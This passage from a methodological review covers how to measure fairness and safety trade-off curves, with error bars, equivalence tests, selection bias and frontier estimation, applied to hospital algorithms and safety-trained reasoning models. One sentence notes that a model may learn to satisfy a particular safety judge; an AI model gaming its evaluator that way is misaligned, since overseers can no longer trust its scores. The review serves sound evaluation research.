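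A test that is too easy can hide the harm a constraint does to a model's ability, because a model that has lost some ability may still answer nearly every question and score almost the same. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart well.

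### What to report

Researchers should say what the objective's label records, who or what produced it, and how it differs from the outcome the institution cares about. If some outcomes are missing, they should report the share missing in each group and how the curve changes under different assumptions about the missing outcomes. Scoring models against even a small set of carefully checked labels, as well as the ordinary ones, can show whether the fairness constraint's apparent effect on the objective changes sign.

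Language-model studies should report the maximum answer length, the prompt format, the grading method, and the share of each model's answers that were cut off or unreadable. If that share differs between the constrained and unconstrained models, researchers should raise the maximum and repeat the test. They should also compare the baseline's score with published results for the same model, since a large difference often points to a fault in the test.

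A reader needs to know the constraint's level both in training and on new data from the population where the system will operate. Researchers should report safety results separately for each test, with the judge, version and number of attempts, because an average can hide a result like the R1-ACT model's 40%. They should also say whether training used the same measure or judge, since the model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. If they release the model's answers where that is safe, other researchers can rescore them with a different judge and redraw the curve.

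## How certain can an estimated curve be?

Each point on a measured trade-off curve depends on which questions or people were in the test, and usually on a single training run. Some published losses are far too large to be due to chance, but others amount to a handful of test questions, a difference that chance could produce.

### Error bars on published scores

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between that score and the one it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If two models are equally good, their scores differ by more than twice this standard error only about 5% of the time.

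The table applies these formulas to the results of Huang and colleagues, who safety-trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on either short refusals (DirectRefusal) or longer reasoning about each request (SafeChain). Their percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 198 GPQA questions and 30 AIME problems.

| Safety data | Test | Correct before | Correct after | Loss (points) | Standard error (points) | Loss in standard errors |
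|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | GPQA | 116 of 198 | 70 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| DirectRefusal | AIME | 12 of 30 | 4 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| DirectRefusal | MATH-500 | 458 of 500 | 244 | 42.8 | 2.6 | 16.7 |
| SafeChain | GPQA | 116 of 198 | 102 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| SafeChain | AIME | 12 of 30 | 9 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain | MATH-500 | 458 of 500 | 437 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

DirectRefusal clearly damaged the model's reasoning, but the 95% confidence interval for the GPQA loss is wide, running from 14 to 33 points.

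The SafeChain results are much less clear. MATH-500 provides the strongest evidence of a loss because it has the most questions, although the loss there is the smallest in points. The AIME loss is the largest, but it amounts to only three problems and is the weakest evidence. The GPQA results alone are not enough to distinguish the SafeChain loss from no loss.

Combining the tests helps, but the weighting matters. Huang and colleagues average the three percentages, which gives 30 AIME problems as much weight as 500 MATH-500 problems. AIME then contributes 84% of the variance, and the average loss of 7.1 points is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Weighting all 728 questions equally gives a smaller loss, 5.2 points, but one that is 2.7 standard errors from zero, so SafeChain probably did reduce reasoning ability. Researchers should choose the weighting before they see the results, so that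 they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

Chance could explain the changes measured in LIMO32B, the model that seemed to lose accuracy without becoming any safer. Its correct answers on GPQA fell from 98 to 82, which is 1.6 standard errors. Its rate of harmful answers rose by one percentage point on 1,000 prompts, which is half a standard error.

### Paired answers and repeated training

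These calculations treat the two scores as if the models had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and hard questions tend to defeat both models. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which the models differ. If the original model alone is right on b questions and the safety-trained model alone is right on c, the loss is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

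For SafeChain on GPQA, b − c is 14. If b = 20 and c = 6, the standard error is 2.5 points and the loss is 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence of damage. If b = 45 and c = 31, the standard error is 4.4 points and the loss is only 1.6 standard errors. Both cases give the same totals, 116 and 102, so readers can tell which one holds only from the results for each question, which take almost no effort to publish.

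Pairing doesn't capture the variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed would produce a different model, and its score might fall by 4 points or by 10. If the drop had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, including that variation would raise a paired standard error of 2.5 points to 3.9 for a single run. Averaging five runs would reduce it to 2.8.

A company deciding whether to release a particular saved model only needs to know how that model performs. But a researcher who says that a training recipe lowers performance by 7 points needs several runs to support the claim, because it applies to models that haven't been trained yet.

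Results can vary between studies by much more than their error bars. When Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B, their MATH-500 score differed from the original by more than eight standard errors. The choice of questions can't explain a gap that large, so something in the training or test set-up must have differed.

### A loss too small to detect

Researchers often report that a constraint caused "no significant loss". Such a result may not rule out a large loss, though readers often take it to mean that there was none. The unpaired confidence interval for SafeChain on GPQA runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 17. It includes zero, so the loss is not significant, but it also includes losses that would matter to anyone who uses the model for science.

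A small test will usually miss a moderate loss. With 198 questions and a standard error of 5 points, a true loss of 5 points would reach statistical significance only about 17% of the time. Detecting a 2-point loss 80% of the time would require about 9,800 questions if both models score near 50%. Pairing the models' results by question would reduce this to about 2,600 if the models differed on 13% of questions.

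The same problem affects the best evidence that fairness reduces performance only negligibly. In the four public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, the small changes in precision had p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the measured one if the true change were zero. The data are therefore compatible with no loss of precision, but they don't rule out a loss large enough to matter.

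A higher p-value can mean weaker evidence that a loss is small. Suppose precision fell by 0.4 points in a hypothetical programme. If the p-value is 0.47, the standard error must be about 0.55 points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.3. If the p-value for the same fall is 0.84, it is higher only because the measurements are noisier. The standard error must then be about 2 points, and a loss of 3.7 points is still plausible.

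An equivalence test is the right way to check whether a change is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the largest change that would be negligible, say one point of precision, and then tries to reject both the claim that the true loss is at least one point and the claim that the true gain is at least one point. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within one point of zero. The invented programme fails this test at both p-values. It would pass with a standard error of 0.3 points instead of 0.55, which would take about 3.4 times as many cohorts. A researcher worried only about losses can test only the claim about losses, using a one-sided "non-inferiority" test.

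The margin for an equivalence test is a practical judgment, because one percentage point of precision is five people in the Kansas mental health programme but 100 students in the Salvadoran school programme. With so few cohorts per programme, the test would also need a t distribution, which widens the interval further. "Negligible" may well describe the results correctly, but establishing that would require an equivalence test.

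### The luckiest of fifty models

A trade-off curve usually shows the best models from a large set, and picking the best makes the curve look better than it is. Suppose 50 models are all exactly 82% accurate, and each is measured with a standard error of one point. The top score will be about 2.2 points above the average, as with the best of 50 training settings earlier, but here the extra points are luck and would disappear if someone tested the winning model on new data. The bias is about 1.5 points with 10 models and about 3.2 with 1,000.

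Testing all the models on the same people reduces the bias, because an easy test raises every score together and doesn't affect the ranking. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias for 50 models halves to about 1.1 points.

A researcher who compares one ordinary model with the luckiest of 50 fair ones will underestimate how much fairness reduces performance, and may even find that it improves performance. In Cruz and Hardt's comparison, the bias worked against their own conclusion, because some of the 1,000 models they compared with their chosen one were bound to score well by luck.

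Luck also affects the constraint axis. If 50 models all have a true gap of six points between groups, and the standard error of each measured gap is three points, about 18 will appear to meet a five-point limit even though none does. A curve drawn from those 18 would show accuracy at a level of fairness that no model had reached.

When the true gap is close to zero, noise has the opposite effect and inflates the measured gap, because researchers report its absolute value. A perfectly fair model whose measured gap has a standard error of three points will show a gap of 2.4 points on average. The strict end of a curve can therefore look impossible to reach even when several models have reached it. Fresh test data remove the selection bias, but only a larger sample reduces the bias from taking absolute values.

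### Intervals around the best achievable curve

Taufiq and colleagues, who trained a single network to cover all trade-off weights, also built confidence intervals for the best achievable trade-off curve. For each required accuracy, the curve gives the smallest gap between groups that any network of a given type can have while reaching that accuracy. An error bar on one model's score doesn't show how far that model is from this curve.

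They begin with data that the network did not train on, usually 10% of the dataset. One of their methods uses Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that accuracy measured on n people is within

√(log(2/α)/(2n))

of the true value. With 2,000 people and α = 0.05, this is 3.0 percentage points. The inequality requires independent observations but makes no assumption about their distribution. They build a similar interval for the gap between groups.

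One trained model is enough to set the upper end of the interval. Suppose the data show with 97.5% confidence that a network is at least 82% accurate, and with 97.5% confidence that its gap is at most nine points. Both statements then hold with at least 95% confidence, so the smallest achievable gap at 82% accuracy is at most nine points. This limit is valid even if the network is badly trained, though a better network would give a tighter one.

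The lower limit is harder to set because the best possible network may be fairer than the one that was trained. The interval has to extend downwards by the difference between them, a method gap measured in fairness instead of accuracy, but the size of this gap is unknown. Taufiq and colleagues estimate it from the two separately trained networks they used to check each curve. If either beats the curve, they lower the limit by the largest difference they find. They also prove that the gap shrinks as training data increase, but only for a model that solves the constrained training problem exactly, which ordinary neural-network training doesn't guarantee.

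The intervals divide the graph into three regions. A method with a result above the interval is "suboptimal", because a fairer model with the same accuracy probably exists. A result inside the interval is "permissible", and one below it is "unlikely", since it would be better than the estimated optimum. "Permissible" is an unfortunate word, because it means only that the data can't show the method to be suboptimal. With a very small sample, almost any result would be permissible.

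In an example on the COMPAS data, Taufiq and colleagues measured the same network on two test samples. The curve from one sample looked clearly worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%, but both lay inside the intervals. A curve from a poorly trained network lay above the intervals.

Across their 12 curves, they judged 21% of results from the "reductions" method suboptimal. This method turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. For three methods that add a smooth fairness penalty to the training loss, the shares were 33%, 14% and 3%. No method had more than 3% of its results in the unlikely region. This gives some reassurance about the lower limits, though all the methods could share a weakness that a future method avoids.

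The 95% guarantee applies to one accuracy level at a time. Across 20 points on the curve, some of the intervals may miss the true value, so the band doesn't contain the whole curve with 95% confidence.

### Can anyone improve on an existing algorithm?

A regulator may not need the curve at all. Under the US law described earlier, the question is whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the firm's needs equally well. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test for such an alternative:

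1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to train a candidate algorithm.
3. Use the other half to test three claims: that the candidate is more accurate for the first group, that it is more accurate for the second, and that the gap between the groups is smaller. Keep the largest of the three p-values, because all three claims must hold.
4. Repeat this with several random splits. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median p-value is below half the chosen significance level.

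The repetition protects against cheating. An analyst who wants to find discrimination could try many splits and report only the most favourable result. With ten independent tries at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The median is much harder to manipulate, because the analyst would have to be lucky in half the splits. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the test is more robust with enough splits than with only one. If the p-values were independent, seven splits would be enough at the 5% level.

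They applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to enrol the highest-risk 3% of patients in a care programme. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get a place. The data cover 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. For each group, accuracy is the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had the following year, since the programme is meant for the sickest people. Unfairness is the difference between the two averages.

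The table gives averages over the seven splits for the hospital's algorithm and for candidates trained to predict illness directly.

| Algorithm | Illnesses, enrolled Black patients | Illnesses, enrolled White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Candidates | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, far below the required 0.025. The candidates reduced the gap by about 82% on average, but the test lets us be confident only that a 64% reduction is possible with no loss of accuracy for either group. Similarly, accuracy for Black patients rose by 16% on average, while the test supports a gain of up to 9% for both groups without worsening the gap.

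The result compares the candidates with an existing algorithm that predicted health costs, not with the best possible predictor of illness, so it doesn't mean that the hospital can always increase fairness without losing accuracy. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the health costs of enrolled patients instead, they could no longer show that an improvement was possible.

That second result could mean that no better algorithm exists, that there are too few data, or that the method for finding candidates was too weak. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect an improvement if the search is certain to find one given enough data and the candidates it finds are not arbitrarily close to perfectly fair. Few practical search methods come with a proof that they meet these conditions, so a company could pass the test because its opponent used a poor search method.

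### Estimating the whole frontier

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, describe every possible algorithm by its error rates for the two groups and estimate the boundary of the region of achievable pairs, without searching for a candidate algorithm. The region is convex because an algorithm can choose between decisions at random.

To find a point on the boundary, they put a weight on each group's errors and, for every type of person, choose the decision with the lower weighted error. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical features. Group A contributes 60, of whom 45 would repay, and group B contributes 40, of whom 10 would repay. Approving everyone makes 15 mistakes in group A and 30 in group B, while rejecting everyone makes 45 in group A and 10 in group B. If every mistake counts equally, approval is better, with 45 mistakes against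 55. If mistakes in group B count double, rejection is better, with a weighted total of 65 against 75. Adding up the best choices over all types of applicant gives one point on the boundary, and changing the weights gives other points. This method doesn't require training a new model for each point, but it does require good estimates of the repayment probabilities.

Liu and Molinari prove that the estimated frontier converges to the true one and work out how its errors behave jointly in all directions. With these results they can test whether an algorithm lies on the frontier. If it doesn't, a less discriminatory alternative exists. They can also put a margin of error on the distance between an algorithm and the fairest point on the frontier, or test whether it is best to leave out an input such as group identity.

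The main assumption is that both decisions have nearly the same expected error for only a few people. If this were true of many people, a tiny error in an estimated probability could reverse many decisions. Features that take only a few values, such as the number of children, can create such ties, so the 2024 draft adds a little random noise to those features.

*Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari, 2025) presents a revised version with a "debiased" estimator, which is designed to be less sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities. Applied to hospital care management algorithms, it also produced alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate.

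This approach gives more information than the test that Auerbach and colleagues propose, but it is less flexible. It considers all possible algorithms, so it can't easily include a rule such as "enrol exactly 3% of patients". The 2024 version also has to measure fairness and accuracy with the same kind of error. Liu and colleagues extended the method to missing outcomes and removed that restriction.

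They also provide a test of whether fairness could justify making predictions worse for both groups. *Algorithm Design*, the source of this definition of the frontier, shows that fairness can justify this only when the inputs are "group skewed", meaning that one group has the lower error rate under both the algorithm that is best for it and the one that is best for the other group. Without such a test, sampling noise could make balanced inputs look skewed, and an institution might lower accuracy for everyone without a good reason.

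### Sampling error falls unevenly on groups

Even an institution that knows exactly which trade-off it wants will miss it, because it has to train on limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which they revised in October 2026, calculate by how much. They study two groups that must share one linear model, as US lending law is commonly taken to require. The institution chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and minimises

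λ × (error in group 1) + (1 − λ) × (error in group 2),

where error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Fairness is the difference between the two groups' errors.

A simple example shows why the combined error can hide a large shift. Suppose a model must use one slope for both groups, and the best slope is 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2. Each group's error increases by the square of the distance between the chosen slope and that group's best slope. With λ = 0.5, the best compromise is a slope of 2, which adds 1 to each group's error. Now suppose limited data lead to an estimate of 2.2.

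| Slope | Added error, group 1 | Added error, group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (intended) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.2 (estimated) | 1.44 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.80 |

The average error barely changes because it is flat at its lowest point. Each group's error is not flat there, so a small amount mistakenly added to the slope raises one group's error by 44% of that amount and lowers the other's by 36%. An institution that monitored only its overall objective would think it had almost reached its target.

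Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a data budget between the groups. If the institution already knows how the features vary in each group, it should collect more outcomes from the group that has more weight in its objective and whose features vary more. If it must learn the features' distribution from the same sample, that rule still applies when the groups are similar. When they are very different, the institution should sample them more equally, because errors in estimating the features' distribution shift the compromise away from the correct one.

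Their final result covers the entire frontier at once, which is stronger than an interval for each point separately. With high probability, the errors that the estimated models produce are close to the intended ones at every λ, and the distance shrinks with the inverse square roots of the two group sizes. More data on the smaller group can therefore be especially useful. With the hospital's 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients, and equal weight on the two square-root terms, doubling the number of White patients would shrink the sum of the terms by 8%. Doubling the number of Black patients would shrink it by 22%, with about one eighth as many new records.

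The guarantee compares a linear model with the best linear model, so it doesn't limit what a more flexible model could achieve. Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression, but their theory doesn't cover neural networks.

### Could language models have the same guarantees?

No one appears to have published a confidence band for the best achievable trade-off between a language model's safety and its other abilities. Of these methods, Taufiq and colleagues' comes closest, but their text experiment used a classifier of online comments, not a chatbot.

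Half of their interval would transfer easily, because any combination of safety and ability that a safety-trained model has reached is achievable, and the only uncertainty is in the measurements. With Hoeffding's inequality, the SafeChain results on 198 GPQA questions and 1,000 harmful prompts show with 95% confidence that a model can score at least 42% on such questions while answering at most 35% of such prompts harmfully. These limits are loose because the inequality allows for the worst case. An exact binomial calculation is much tighter for rates near zero. For example, the DirectRefusal model gave 8 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, so its upper limit is 5.1% with Hoeffding's inequality and about 1.6% with the binomial calculation.

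The other half, a limit on how much better a model could do, is harder to establish. Training two extra models with the same recipe would reveal little. Two more standard runs on DirectRefusal, for example, would probably not have revealed the 41-point improvement in reasoning that s1.1-7B later gained from rephrased data and QLoRA. The extra models would need different training methods, and even then the interval would not account for methods that nobody has invented.

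Liu and Molinari's approach requires the expected loss from every possible decision. A lender has two decisions, but a chatbot has a vast number of possible answers. Researchers could make the problem manageable by saving a fixed set of answers to each prompt and estimating the best trade-off among them. Chittepu and colleagues did part of this work with their confidence interval for the multiplier. A frontier estimated from saved answers would apply only to choosing among those answers, and a retrained model could do better.

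The test for an existing algorithm looks easiest to adapt. A company would compare its current model with a candidate on new prompts and test several claims together, such as higher accuracy, fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests. The prompts must not have been used to train or tune either model, and the people who chose the candidate must not have seen them. Public benchmarks often fail this condition, since developers may have used them to train models or pick settings.

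All these methods also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. This is often reasonable for a patient database, but for a chatbot it would require a random sample of real requests, and few benchmarks are close to that. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly sampled requests, its true rate of harmful answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests, again with no harmful answers. Neither figure applies to an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.
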